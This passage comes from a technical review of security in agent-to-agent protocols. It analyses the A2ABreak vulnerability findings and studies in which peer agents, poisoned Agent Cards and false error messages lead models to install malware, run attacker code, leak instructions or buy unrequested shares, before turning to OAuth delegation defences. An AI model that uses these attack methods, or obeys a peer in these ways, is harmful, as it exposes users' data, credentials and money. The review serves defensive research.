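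The screening company's agent then needs access to the manufacturer's paid account with a company register. It pauses the task and asks for access, and the request passes back through the compliance firm's agent and the purchasing agent to the manager. A2A doesn't require the request to identify the agent that needs access or the agents in between. To the manager, it looks like a request from her own purchasing agent.

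She gets an access key from the register, which has no better information than she does about who will use the key. If the compliance firm's agent is malicious, it can keep the key when it receives it and use it later for other purposes.

Ghumare advises sending credentials outside the chain, over a channel that the requesting agent controls, because every agent in the chain could otherwise read them. If everyone followed this advice, the compliance firm's agent would never see the key. This is an objection to the attack because A2ABreak assumes that everyone follows the specification's recommendations. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the protocol never identifies the agent that should receive the key, so nobody can enforce its protection over several hops. A malicious intermediary might therefore present its own channel as the screening company's. That seems plausible, but they don't explain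 this step, and needing it makes the attack harder than their description of a key passing down the chain suggests.

One proposal is to send a signed record of the original requester and the chain of intermediaries with the task, and to include that record in every request for access. The key should also work only for its intended recipient, so that an intermediary that copied it could not use it.

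The missing identity is a problem even without an attacker. At Eon, the right answer to a question can depend on who is asking, because teams define terms such as "active customer" differently. Without the asker's identity, the remote agent would answer as if software had asked. Eon came across this gap in ordinary use, which is good evidence that it exists but doesn't show that anyone has exploited it.

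### What the accuracy figures measure

Lotfi and colleagues report a precision of 73.3%, with 11 of 15 distinct candidates confirmed. Three of the researchers who built the method confirmed the findings, taking 15 minutes or less for each. They applied their own rule about what counts as a deliberate gap, and the A2A maintainers would probably have confirmed fewer. If the 15 candidates were a random sample of what the method produces, a sample this small would give a 95% confidence interval for its precision of about 48% to 89%.

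They also report an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision P with recall R, the share of real vulnerabilities that the method finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With P = 11/15, the formula gives 84.6% only if R = 1, or 100% recall, which would mean that the method missed nothing. But measuring recall requires a list of the actual vulnerabilities, and Lotfi and colleagues had no such list for A2A. They could only count the candidates that their own method had produced. The automatic check didn't reject any candidate that they considered real, so recall among those candidates was 100%. The score doesn't account for vulnerabilities that never became candidates.

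Another of their tests suggests that the method can miss parts of a protocol. They ran the first two stages on 14 other protocols for which researchers had already drawn up state machines. Their software recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions (71%), even after a language model had matched differently worded labels. If it missed a similar share of A2A's transitions, the search could have missed attacks that use them. The true recall is unknown, and the "84.6% F1" figure should carry little weight.

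The formal models are better evidence, but only for the three findings described above. Lotfi and colleagues wrote each attack as a small mathematical model that included A2A's existing protections, then used software to search for a violation. The software found one in each model, and none after they added the proposed safeguard. This shows that the attacks and repairs are logically consistent, but not that the researchers translated the specification correctly. If a modeller leaves out a rule about who owns a context, the software will find an intruder even if the real specification contains that rule.

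Lotfi and colleagues did not run any of the eleven attacks against a working A2A system, and they leave a testbed to future work. Li and colleagues partly fill this gap by running six attacks on the A2A project's official demonstration programs for travel, healthcare and finance. Several succeeded in every trial. Two of the six resemble findings 10 and 11. In one, tasks refer back to one another until the system gives up, and in the other, an attacker opens many tasks that need input and never supplies it. Demonstration programs are usually less well defended than commercial products, so the attacks would probably succeed less often in practice.

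Another of Li and colleagues' attacks, capability cloaking, involves agents with abilities that their cards don't mention. The researchers measure its effect by how much the system's performance on ordinary tasks drops. This test would miss an agent that did its job perfectly and kept a copy of the data, because performance wouldn't drop.

### How much of this is new

Lotfi and colleagues present all eleven vulnerabilities as new, which overstates their novelty. Habler, Huang and colleagues (2025) published a threat analysis, *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol*, two weeks after Google announced A2A. They used MAESTRO, a framework for finding threats to AI agents, as did the Cloud Security Alliance in *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*. Ghumare reports that the Alliance put spoofed cards and weak server identity at the top of its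 list for one layer of the system. Louck and colleagues looked mainly at sensitive data and how long access tokens last.

The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) had already named fake agent advertisements and endless delegation loops as threats to A2A. At least findings 1, 3, 10 and 11 therefore had close precedents in this survey, the attacks of Li and colleagues, or amit-raut's report.

A2ABreak's contribution is to tie each problem to particular sections of the specification and argue that it remains when everyone switches on the optional safeguards. Finding 1, for example, shows that signatures wouldn't prevent cards from listing false skills, a question that a warning about spoofed cards leaves open.

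### What the maintainers have changed

Lotfi and colleagues reported to the A2A project only the two findings they consider most severe, context injection and identity loss. They write that the project's steering committee "has responded" and that they are working with it on the specification. They don't say what the response was, so it is unclear whether the committee has accepted either finding.

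A working draft of the specification adds rules for the "auth required" state, according to AGNTCY's description of 25 August 2026. Under these rules, an agent must not treat the pause itself as permission for anything. It also must not assume that a credential it received during one pause covers later messages on the same task, unless the agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an extension specifies that it does. This probably helps with finding 8, in which an agent gains too much authority. AGNTCY doesn't link the change to A2ABreak.

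The draft doesn't define what a permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY also lists no standard way to tie a credential to one task.

Software built on A2A has improved too. WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026) reports that the Java software kit now has an interface for deciding which user may access which task. This is useful for a compliance firm with many clients, but the interface belongs to one kit and the protocol doesn't require it. It also applies to tasks, which the specification already protected better than contexts.

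### Which attacks depend on opacity

Lotfi and colleagues argue that opaque execution gives A2A a broader attack surface than MCP has. If opacity caused the attacks, making agents transparent should stop them. The table sorts the eleven findings by cause, which involves some judgement, especially for the eight with little detail.

| Cause | Findings | Part played by opacity | Could it happen with tool servers? |
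|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody checks claims or keys** | 1, 2 | It makes misuse of the data harder to notice. | Yes. Tool descriptions are also the provider's own claims, and users of postmark-mcp trusted an impostor. |
| **Access checks are missing or come too early** | 3, 4, 6, 7 | None. The agent under attack may be honest. | Yes, if a server stores data under a handle, sends long streams of updates or accepts addresses from callers. |
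| **Nothing protects a result sent in pieces** | 5 | None. | Yes, if a server sends results in pieces. |
| **Identity and limits on authority get lost in a chain** | 8, 9 | It hides who is further down the chain. | Yes, if servers call other servers, although MCP's authorisation rules forbid passing on the client's token. |
| **Nothing ends a wait** | 10, 11 | It makes a circle of agents harder to see. | Less often. An MCP server that needs input replies to the call and doesn't have to keep a request open. |

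No finding depends on opacity alone, and opacity seems to play no part in five of the eleven. The proposed repairs support this. The compliance firm could check who owns a context, or attach a signed record of the delegation chain, and both attacks would fail without the firm revealing its matching rules or its agent's reasoning.

Some risks from opacity would remain after the repairs. A competent agent with an audited skill, a genuine card and correct permissions can still keep a copy of 400 sets of bank details. Lotfi and colleagues use this danger to explain why A2A differs from MCP, but their method is designed to find missing rules that would stop an attack, not dangers of this kind. A2A could add a rule against secret copies, but the client couldn't check whether the agent obeyed it.

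"Broader" also implies a comparison with MCP, but A2ABreak examined only A2A. Lotfi and colleagues leave the security gap between the two protocols for future work. Most of their eleven findings have a counterpart among tool servers, so the count can't show that A2A has more weaknesses.

There are better reasons to think A2A gives an attacker more room. It encourages long conversations that agents remember, and chains in which the same agent is both client and server. AGNTCY also points out that an MCP call names the tool to be used, whereas an A2A message doesn't name the skill. The manufacturer's network filter can block a tool called "edit bank details", but with A2A it would have to infer the request from free text.

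These are differences in what each protocol makes easy, and they shrink when a tool server has an agent behind it. Running A2ABreak on the MCP specification would test the "broader" claim directly. If that specification took about as much work, building the state machine and searching it five times would cost about $66 in model fees at the prices Lotfi and colleagues report, and the review would take a few hours.

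## Do models trust other agents more than they should?

Protocol rules determine who may send a message but not how the model responds to it. Even if the A2A project adopted every fix that Lotfi and colleagues propose, the purchasing agent's model might still do something foolish because the compliance firm's agent asked it to.

### Why a peer's message is harder to handle than a tool result

For a supplier lookup, the host can tell its model not to treat anything in a tool result as an instruction. Models don't follow this rule perfectly, but it has almost no downside because supplier records don't need to contain instructions.

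The same rule would break the compliance job. The purchasing agent should supply a missing registration number when the compliance firm's agent asks for it. The compliance firm's agent gets all its work as requests from other agents, so it would do nothing if it ignored them. Each model therefore has to judge which requests fit the job. A request for a registration number fits, unlike one for the payroll file, but a request for bank details "to rule out payment fraud" may or may not.

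A database returns fields, and the host can reject a value of the wrong type. A peer writes free text, so it can give reasons for a request and make it sound like part of the job. It can also try again after a refusal. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports a test on an A2A system in which a main agent coordinated several others. One prompt designed to extract sensitive information failed in all five trials when the researchers sent it once, but succeeded in three of five when they repeated it up to 15 times. Five trials are too few to establish a rate, but a tool that returns one result per call has fewer chances to repeat a request until the model complies.

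Pausing to ask a question may add to the risk. *ASPI* (2026), a test of ten models, found that agents became more vulnerable to injected instructions when they sought clarification of an ambiguous task. An agent that has just asked what to do is probably readier to act on any reply. Such pauses are a normal part of work in A2A.

### A harmful request from a user, a document and a peer

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in agents that could run commands on a computer. The attacker tried to make the agent install malware in three ways. In the first, a user asked for it directly. In the second, the researchers hid the request in a document that the agent retrieved while answering an innocent question. In the third, one agent read such a document and passed the command to a second agent, which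 controlled the computer.

Seventeen of the 18 models (94.4%) installed the malware when the instruction came from the user, 15 (83.3%) when it came from the document, and all 18 when it came from the peer agent. Llama 4 never installed it on instructions from the user or the document, but did on instructions from the peer. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and that safety training mainly covers requests from people.

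These percentages make the models look more uniform than they were. The researchers used six prompts with up to three runs each, and they counted a model as vulnerable if even one run succeeded. In their detailed results, which cover 108 combinations of model and prompt, the malware ran in about 80 (74%) when the prompt came from the user, 63 (58%) when it came from a document and 88 (81%) when it came from a peer. Claude 4 Sonnet gave in to one of the six prompts from the user and four from the peer, but about five of the 18 models gave in to fewer prompts from the peer than from the user.

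The wording of the request also changed with the sender. When the command came from the user or the document, it was surrounded by conspicuous text, such as demands to run it immediately without asking for confirmation, and several models recognised this as malicious. The second agent received only the command, and the developer had told it in its standing instructions that other agents would invoke it "to complete specific operations". The models may have complied because the message looked less suspicious, or because the developer had told them to work for other agents. Neither explanation would show that models trust peers by default. A fairer comparison would have had a user send the same bare command under the same instructions.

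In a follow-up test that supports this, Lupinacci and colleagues gave three of the models a tool meant only for checking whether another computer was reachable. Attacks through the user and the document could still get all three models to pass a harmful command through the tool. Attacks through the peer failed with all three, because the second agent took only the computer's address from the message. With a more versatile tool that could start other programs, attacks through the peer again succeeded with all three. What the agent could do seems to have mattered at least as much as who made the request.

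### An honest agent that passes on a false report

An agent can relay a harmful request without being malicious. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested three popular frameworks for building teams of agents (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT), using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In a typical set-up, a coordinator assigns work to agents that browse the web, read files or run code, and uses their reports to choose the next step.

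The attacker controlled only a web page or a file, and used a false error message in it to claim that the content would open only if the system ran a certain program. The reading agent reported the error, so the coordinator received the attacker's claim as a status report from another agent on its team and told the coding agent to run the program. Triedman and colleagues describe this as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority.

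In the main web test, the reported average attack success rates range from 45% to 64%, depending on the set-up. The averages for AutoGen don't match the figures for individual models, apparently because two columns were swapped. The individual figures give averages of about 49% to 77%. Three older types of prompt injection worked in at most 1% of trials. GPT-4o never ran harmful code when a user asked for it directly, but teams built on GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of the web trials.

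One agent's refusal didn't reliably stop the team. In one run, the coding agent refused to write a harmful program. The file-reading agent then wrote one, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several other runs, the coding agent wrote warnings into the code but reported success to the coordinator, which ordered it to run the code.

The experiment shows that an honest partner offers limited protection. A supplier could plant a similar false error in its company documents, and the compliance firm's agent could unknowingly pass it on. The experiment doesn't show that a report from an agent is more persuasive than one from a tool, because all these agents belonged to one application and an ordinary file-reading tool could have returned the original false error.

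### A remote agent that keeps asking

Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a more gradual attack in October 2025. A financial assistant with access to a user's investments asked a malicious research assistant for market news through A2A. The research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions before delivering the news, and the financial assistant's answers revealed its instructions, its list of tools and its earlier conversation with the user.

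In a second demonstration, the research assistant added requirements to the job, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not requested. This version assumed that the attacker knew which tools the financial assistant had.

A user would probably not have noticed either attack. In the log of the first, the request for news is in row 10, the final answer is in row 28, and the unwanted exchange fills the rows between them. A developer's screen showed those rows, but an ordinary chat window would have shown only the news.

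Unit 42 gives no success rate, so its demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. The group writes that it hasn't seen the attack in real-world use and that the attack doesn't come from a flaw in A2A itself. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) cites a similar result by Kim and colleagues, who got an outside agent to trigger sensitive operations in an internal MCP tool without breaking any protocol rule.

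Unit 42 also argues that the attack isn't possible in MCP, because tool servers generally keep no history and don't rely on AI models. That reasoning holds for the supplier database but not for an agent behind `screen_supplier`. The better distinction is who answers the other side's questions. In MCP the user is meant to answer them, whereas the financial assistant's model answered by itself.

### How newer models respond to peers

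These three studies used models from 2024 and 2025, so their results are dated. Nobody appears to have published a replication with 2026 models. Newer experiments with other designs have had mixed results.

*AECP* (2026) reports on teams of coding agents running Claude Opus 4.6, with one compromised member. The compromised agent told its teammates to make a malicious code change, claiming that different parts of the program needed it to work together. The instruction reached a teammate in 19 of 20 cases, and a teammate made the change in eight of the 20 (40%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, about 22% to 61%. The request looked like everyday work, unlike the shouted commands in Lupinacci and colleagues' prompts.

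More obvious pressure seems to work less well. *The Troy Moment* (2026) gave current models, including Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, impossible tasks in which some edits were forbidden. Sol made no forbidden edit after learning that another agent had made one, whether or not that agent had been punished. In some of the recorded reasoning, the news was treated as a trap or an injection attempt. Forged authorisation did change behaviour when combined with certain instructions. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent refused more than 14 versions of a request to spread harmful messages to other agents.

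Newer models may have learned to detect crude manipulation but still accept malicious requests that look like normal teamwork. That would fit these results, but the evidence that they still accept such requests comes from one experiment with 20 cases.

### Does it matter who sends the message?

To find out whether models trust peers more than tools, researchers would have to send the same request once as a tool result and once as a peer's message, with nothing else changed. No published experiment seems to have done this with harmful requests.

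Some studies do compare attacks through different channels. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), which reports attacks on a system of six agents, ranks types of attack differently than El Yagoubi and colleagues did in the experiments on private data described earlier.

| Success rate of attacks through | Peer agents | Tools or documents | Direct prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lupinacci and colleagues, by model and prompt | about 81% | about 58% | about 74% |
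| *Beyond Single-Model Injection* | 31% | 43% | 19% |
| El Yagoubi and colleagues | 82.9% | 78.9% | 79.8% |

None of these studies used identical attacks in every channel, so a high rate in one channel may only mean that the researchers wrote better attacks for it. El Yagoubi and colleagues add that their rates may be so close because existing defences fail against nearly every attack.

*Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) makes the most careful comparison, but it does not include peer agents. Syed and Yasaei placed the same malicious instruction in a user's message, a tool's description or a tool's output. They tested ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on 98 attacks. When comparing descriptions with outputs, they also kept the available tools the same. Models trained specifically for agent work followed the instruction in 53.3% of cases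 when it was in a description and 6.7% when it was in an output. Syed and Yasaei interpret this to mean that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data.

A peer's reply could fall on either side of that line, possibly depending on the host's software. In Unit 42's log, the exchanges with the research assistant appear as function calls and function responses. The financial assistant's model apparently received its peer's messages in the same form as tool results, and still carried out the requests in them.

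*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) comes closer to testing trust in peers, but with unreliable information instead of requests. Six models adopted information from another agent in 39.0% of cases when it arrived as a tool result, 36.7% when the user passed it on, and 37.4% when it appeared under a heading as background. For the output of a program that runs code, the corresponding rates were 40.2%, 1.8% and 3.8%. The channel therefore made little difference for information from an agent, although it made a large difference for code output.

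A message's stated sender can affect how a model responds even when the words stay the same. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) studied models that debated answers with one another. Relabelling a peer's text as the model's own affected the answer about 40 times as much as moving the text to another position. In one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, a peer's claimed track record had more influence than its claimed status. A malicious agent might therefore gain more by inventing a good record than by posing as a superior, although debating an answer is quite different from obeying a harmful request.

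Even a matched test of tools and peers could be hard to interpret. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a set of three studies with Claude Opus 5, notes that a real tool result differs from ordinary text in its role, format, position and link to an earlier call. Any of these could explain why a model believes one more than the other. An experiment on trust in peers would have to change only the sender's identity.

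### Instructions in an Agent Card

A remote agent can try to influence the client before they exchange any messages, because the client's model often reads the agent's card when it decides where to send a task. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates this with a malicious agent that put instructions in its card. The host placed the card's text in its model's context, where the model could mistake a description for a command. The talk *One Agent to Rule Them All* also attributes the weakness to copying an outside agent's card into the delegating agent's instructions. Unit 42 warns that the skills and examples listed on a card can also lead a client to reveal sensitive context or credentials.

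This is the A2A version of tool poisoning, and Syed and Yasaei's results suggest that it could be effective. Nine of the ten models they tested followed malicious instructions more often in a tool's description than in its output, and Eon's assistant, for example, turns each Agent Card into a tool description. Syed and Yasaei didn't test Agent Cards, so this is an inference. As with false skills, a signature on the card wouldn't help.

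As with tools, the manufacturer's staff could write the descriptions that its model reads and let ordinary software handle the card's address and login requirements. This is easy with five compliance firms, but it defeats the purpose if the agent is supposed to find new partners by itself, because the card is then most of the information it has about them.

### What the defences can do, and what they cost

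One defence is for the host to label each passage as the user's, the database's or the compliance firm's, and to tell the model whose instructions count. Labels are easy to add, but an attacker can write false ones. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested a command to steal a file, wrapped in 212 different texts and inserted into web pages. Some of the texts labelled the command as the user's. These were 24% of the texts, but they made up all of the top 5% when ranked by how strongly the model's internal state resembled its response to a real user. In 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded more often when that resemblance was stronger.

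Deng and colleagues want message formats to distinguish instructions from content, and software to enforce the separation at every step of a delegation chain. That would stop a supplier's address from passing as part of the manufacturer's request. It wouldn't settle whether the purchasing agent should grant a request that really comes from the compliance firm.

Filters can also check the messages between agents, which a filter on user input does not cover. *ChannelGuard* (2026) tests such a defence on two open models, Qwen and Llama, and on GPT-5. The defence stopped 23 prompt injections on Qwen and 20 on Llama that had succeeded without it, and no attack succeeded only with the defence in place. On GPT-5 it stopped six but let through one that the undefended system had resisted. The GPT-5 difference could be due to chance (p = 0.125), partly because fewer attacks succeeded without the defence.

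A stricter approach separates planning from untrusted text. One model writes the plan from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, reads the replies and extracts the details the plan needs, such as the verdict on each supplier. A hostile reply could still cause a false verdict, but it couldn't add a step to the plan, such as buying shares.

Following a fixed plan makes the agent less flexible. The purchasing agent can supply a missing registration number only if the plan allows for that question, and anything unexpected has to go to a person. Triedman and colleagues also warn that defences in general might block the changes of course that complex tasks need, but they leave measuring this to future work. *AECP* goes further and removes messages between coding agents altogether. None of the 20 malicious instructions then reached a teammate, but this result was almost guaranteed,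 because the compromised agent kept trying to send messages through a channel that no longer existed. The test didn't cover instructions hidden in the code that the agents share.

Constant suspicion also hurts performance. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures this in a game where agents had a limited budget for checking a teammate's work. The four most capable of the six models cut their checks by about 60% to 85% once the teammate had proved reliable. The model that never learned to trust did worst in every scenario with an unreliable teammate or other adversity, and 99% of its losses came from the penalty for failing to decide rather than from misplaced trust. No single policy was best in every scenario. An agent that checks less once a teammate seems reliable gives an attacker a reason to behave well at first.

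Unit 42 considers user confirmation the most effective defence. Before a sensitive action, the application pauses and asks the user through a fixed part of the screen or a separate notification. The model must not write the question, because a misled model could describe a share purchase as a routine step. With this check, the user in the second demonstration would have seen an order for ten shares and could have refused it.

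Confirmation of this kind would not have prevented the leak in the first demonstration, because the financial assistant gave away information by answering questions, without using a sensitive tool. The application would have to ask the user before sending each message, or check the messages automatically. If 5% of the manufacturer's 400 suppliers had no registration number, the purchasing manager would face 20 questions about those alone, and she might soon approve them without reading them.

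Unit 42 therefore also suggests comparing each message from the remote agent with the user's original request and ending the conversation if the message strays too far. This would probably catch a share purchase during a request for news. But a request for bank details is much closer to the subject of a supplier check, and a filter strict enough to block it might also block the question about the registration number.

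## How can authority pass along a chain of agents without being misused?

With an access rule, a database can refuse to change a bank account however convincing the request is, while a message filter has to judge whether the request is reasonable. But the rule helps only if the database checks the rights of whoever wants the change, and in a chain of agents it often checks someone else's rights instead.

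### A compiler with two masters

In Triedman and colleagues' tests, the coordinator that caused an attacker's code to run was a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare let it write to any file there. The same directory held the billing records. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

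Hardy couldn't find an obviously faulty line of code. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to every file in that directory, because some customers might have a right to write there, and a list of forbidden files would need updating whenever a new one was added. He concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It wrote the statistics with Tymshare's authority and the debugging output with the customer's, but it had no way to specify which authority the operating system should apply to each write.

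Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give their holder permission to use it. The customer hands the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to hand over.

The same confusion can arise in the compliance job. Suppose the purchasing agent is allowed to edit supplier records, while the compliance firm's agent has no access to the database. The compliance firm's agent writes that supplier 212 has changed banks and asks the purchasing agent to enter the new account number so that the check can finish. If the purchasing agent does so, the database accepts the change because the agent's login is valid and has permission to edit. The next payment to supplier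 212 then goes to whoever owns that account. This can happen even if the compliance firm is honest, because its agent may be relaying a fraudster's instruction.

Hardy's compiler was easier to repair than the purchasing agent in one respect, because a programmer could find the places in its code that wrote files and specify an authority for each. In the purchasing agent, the manager's instructions and the compliance firm's messages go into the same model, and no line of code separates the actions it takes for the manager from those it takes for the firm.

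### Knowing who sent a request

Authentication establishes who sent a request, while authorisation establishes whether the sender may have a particular action carried out. With a signed card and a proper login, the purchasing agent can be certain that the message about supplier 212 came from the compliance firm, but that doesn't give the firm the right to change bank accounts. Fane (2026), in *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)*, one of several proposed standards for agents, states that a valid identity is not permission to act and that "trust is not transitive". If the manufacturer trusts the compliance firm and the firm trusts the screening company, that doesn't mean the manufacturer has authorised the screening company to do anything.

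The database checked the purchasing agent's right to edit records. It couldn't check the compliance firm's, because the request didn't mention the firm. To make the right check, a system has to know which agent is acting, for whom, and what that person has allowed.

### Three ways to hand over access

Suppose the screening company's agent, at the end of the chain, has to search a company register that the manufacturer pays for. There are three common ways to give it access.

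The purchasing manager could share her own password or access key. This is quick to set up, but every agent in the chain can then do whatever she can, and the register can't distinguish her from any of them. If someone downloads the whole register overnight, the log contains only her name. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, shared or borrowed credentials make it impossible to tell what acted, for whom and with what authority.

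Alternatively, each agent could log in as itself. The login then identifies the screening company's agent to the register, but not the customer the call is for, which is the identity loss that Lotfi and colleagues found in A2A. The agent also needs enough rights to serve all its customers. If it can use the register accounts of 50 customers, a request from one customer could reach the other 49 accounts unless the agent itself prevents this. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent then has broad rights of its own and takes requests from people who don't have them.

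The third way is to issue a new credential at each step. The credential identifies both the user and the acting agent and permits only what the next step requires. This method takes the most work, but it is the only one that gives the register enough information to make the right check.

### One permission and three tokens

OAuth, the login standard that MCP recommends, has an extension called token exchange for passing authority along a chain of agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical rules, published it as a standard in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. The standard distinguishes between impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the service that receives a token can't tell the agent from the user, although the token can still limit what the agent does and for how long. With delegation,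 the agent keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the agent and the user.

In the example, the manufacturer's login service issues the tokens, and the register has agreed to accept them. The purchasing manager logs in and approves the supplier check. The purchasing agent then sends the login service a subject token, which represents the manager it is working for, and an actor token, which represents the agent itself. The subject token can include a field called `may_act`, which names the party allowed to act for the manager. If the request is valid, the login service issues a new token, which the purchasing agent attaches to its message to the compliance firm.

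The compliance firm's agent can't use this token at the register, because the token is intended for the firm. The agent has to take it back to the login service and exchange it for one it can send to the screening company. The screening company then exchanges that token for one the register will accept.

| Field | Purchasing agent to compliance firm | Compliance firm to screening company | Screening company to register |
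|---|---|---|---|
| **User** (`sub`) | Purchasing manager | Purchasing manager | Purchasing manager |
| **Current actor** (`act`) | Purchasing agent | Compliance firm's agent | Screening company's agent |
| **Earlier actors** (nested `act`) | None | Purchasing agent | Compliance firm's agent, purchasing agent |
| **Permitted actions** (`scope`) | Search, download accounts, order certificates | Search, download accounts | Search |
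| **Intended recipient** (`aud`) | Compliance firm's agent | Screening company's agent | Register |
| **Expiry** (`exp`) | 11:00 | 10:30 | 10:15 |

If the screening company's agent misbehaves, it can search the register until 10:15, but it can't order certificates at the manufacturer's expense or log in to the supplier database. In the attack that Lotfi and colleagues describe, by contrast, the compliance firm's agent got an access key that it could keep and use for other purposes.

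The narrowing in the table is the login service's policy, not a rule of the standard. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but don't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. They also leave it to the login service whether to identify the acting agent. A company could therefore follow the standard and still give every agent in the chain the manager's full rights.

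An agent can also carelessly request too much authority, because a token covers every combination of the requested actions and recipients. If an agent needs to search the register and edit the supplier database, and requests both in one token, it also requests permission to edit the register. Using two separate tokens would avoid this.

The standard also does not link a new token to the one it came from. If the manager withdraws her approval at 10:05, the screening company's token may keep working until 10:15 unless the login service has its own way of passing on the cancellation. A ten-minute delay hardly matters for searches, but it would matter for payments.

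### Whether earlier agents in the chain count

The register's token lists the compliance firm's agent as an earlier actor. Under the standard, the register must base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". So even if the register has barred the compliance firm for copying its data, it cannot refuse a request just for having passed through the firm.

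This rule makes sense because if earlier actors could help later ones gain access, attackers would have a reason to invent respectable earlier actors. The login service signs the token as a whole, but *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (2026), an anonymous note to the OAuth mailing list, points out that the steps are not signed individually, so a dishonest agent might get a service to record a handover that never took place. Under this rule, the login service can still stop the compliance firm one step earlier, when the firm asks to exchange its token and is not yet part of the history.

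The history is still useful for investigating an incident, as long as nobody treats it as proof. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue that the current standard lets a token list earlier actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating that list over several exchanges. To make the history more reliable, they propose six sets of rules, which differ partly in how much of the chain each discloses.

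The compliance firm may not want to disclose its subcontractors. Token exchange already makes them harder to keep secret, because the screening company has to identify itself to the manufacturer's login service to get a token. The manufacturer then learns of a company that the firm could have hidden under opaque execution. This happens only if the screening company needs the manufacturer's permission for something. If it needs only the supplier records, the compliance firm can send them without asking for a token.

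### Why an intermediary can't use a bound token

An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it. Naming one server as the intended recipient prevents anyone from using the token elsewhere, but a thief can still use it at that server. The danger is greatest when a token or key passes through other agents to reach the one that needs it.

Binding ties the token to a cryptographic key. In a scheme called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the screening company's agent creates a private key, which it never shares, and a matching public key. The login service puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request to the register, the agent sends the token and a short statement signed with the private key, which includes the time, a unique number, the kind of request and the address it is calling. The register checks that the signature matches the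 fingerprint. The compliance firm's agent could copy the token as it passes through, but it can't sign a new statement without the private key. A copied statement is of little use to it, because each one is valid only briefly and only for that kind of request to that address.

Mutual TLS does much the same at the connection level. When the agent opens an encrypted connection to the register, it presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The token works only over a connection made with that certificate.

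Both schemes depend on the login service having the right public key. If the screening company's agent sends its key up the chain along with its request for access, the compliance firm's agent could replace that key with its own, and the login service would bind the token to the wrong party. The login service therefore has to get the key another way, for example from a web address that the screening company controls. Binding shows which party holds the key, but not what code that party is running.

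### Permissions that can only shrink

With token exchange, every agent has to contact the login service before it can pass on a narrower permission. Some capability tokens let the holder narrow them without asking anyone. In one design, known as a macaroon, the register issues a token *T* and a code computed from it with a secret key *K*. Each holder can add a restriction *r*, such as "search only" or "expires at 10:15", and compute a new code from the old one:

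c₀ = HMAC(K, T)

c₁ = HMAC(c₀, r₁)

c₂ = HMAC(c₁, r₂)

HMAC is a function that mixes a secret with some text and that nobody can practically run backwards. The compliance firm's agent passes on the token, both restrictions and c₂, but keeps c₁ to itself. To remove the second restriction, the screening company's agent would need c₁, and it can't work this out from c₂. The register knows *K*, so it can recompute the whole series and check that the final code matches. If S₀ is the set of actions the register first allowed and each later set belongs to the next agent, then:

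S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *InterSAGE* for signing the limits on an agent's powers into its credential, mainly because the last agent in a chain then can't do anything the first one couldn't, even if a policy along the way contains a mistake. Most competing designs, they say, check permissions against a policy at the time of use, so a misconfigured policy could silently widen an agent's powers. Their design exists only on paper so far, and they leave detailed proofs and performance tests to later publications. Fane proposes a similar rule for tokens that a service issues, under which an agent can't have any permission that the agent delegating to it lacks, and the number of further delegations is limited. His reference software doesn't yet issue the tokens that would record such a chain.

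When an agent narrows a token without a login service, the manufacturer may not learn which agents ended up with the permission, whereas token exchange would let it see the chain. The narrowed token is also still a bearer token unless one of its restrictions ties it to a key.

Capabilities would block the request to change supplier 212's bank account if the purchasing agent's software used only the permissions sent with an outside request to carry it out. The compliance firm's agent can't send permission to edit supplier records because it has none. But the purchasing agent still needs its own permission to edit records when the manager asks. If the compliance firm's message leads its model to "correct" the account number as part of the manager's job, the software will use the manager's permission, and the confused deputy problem will recur.

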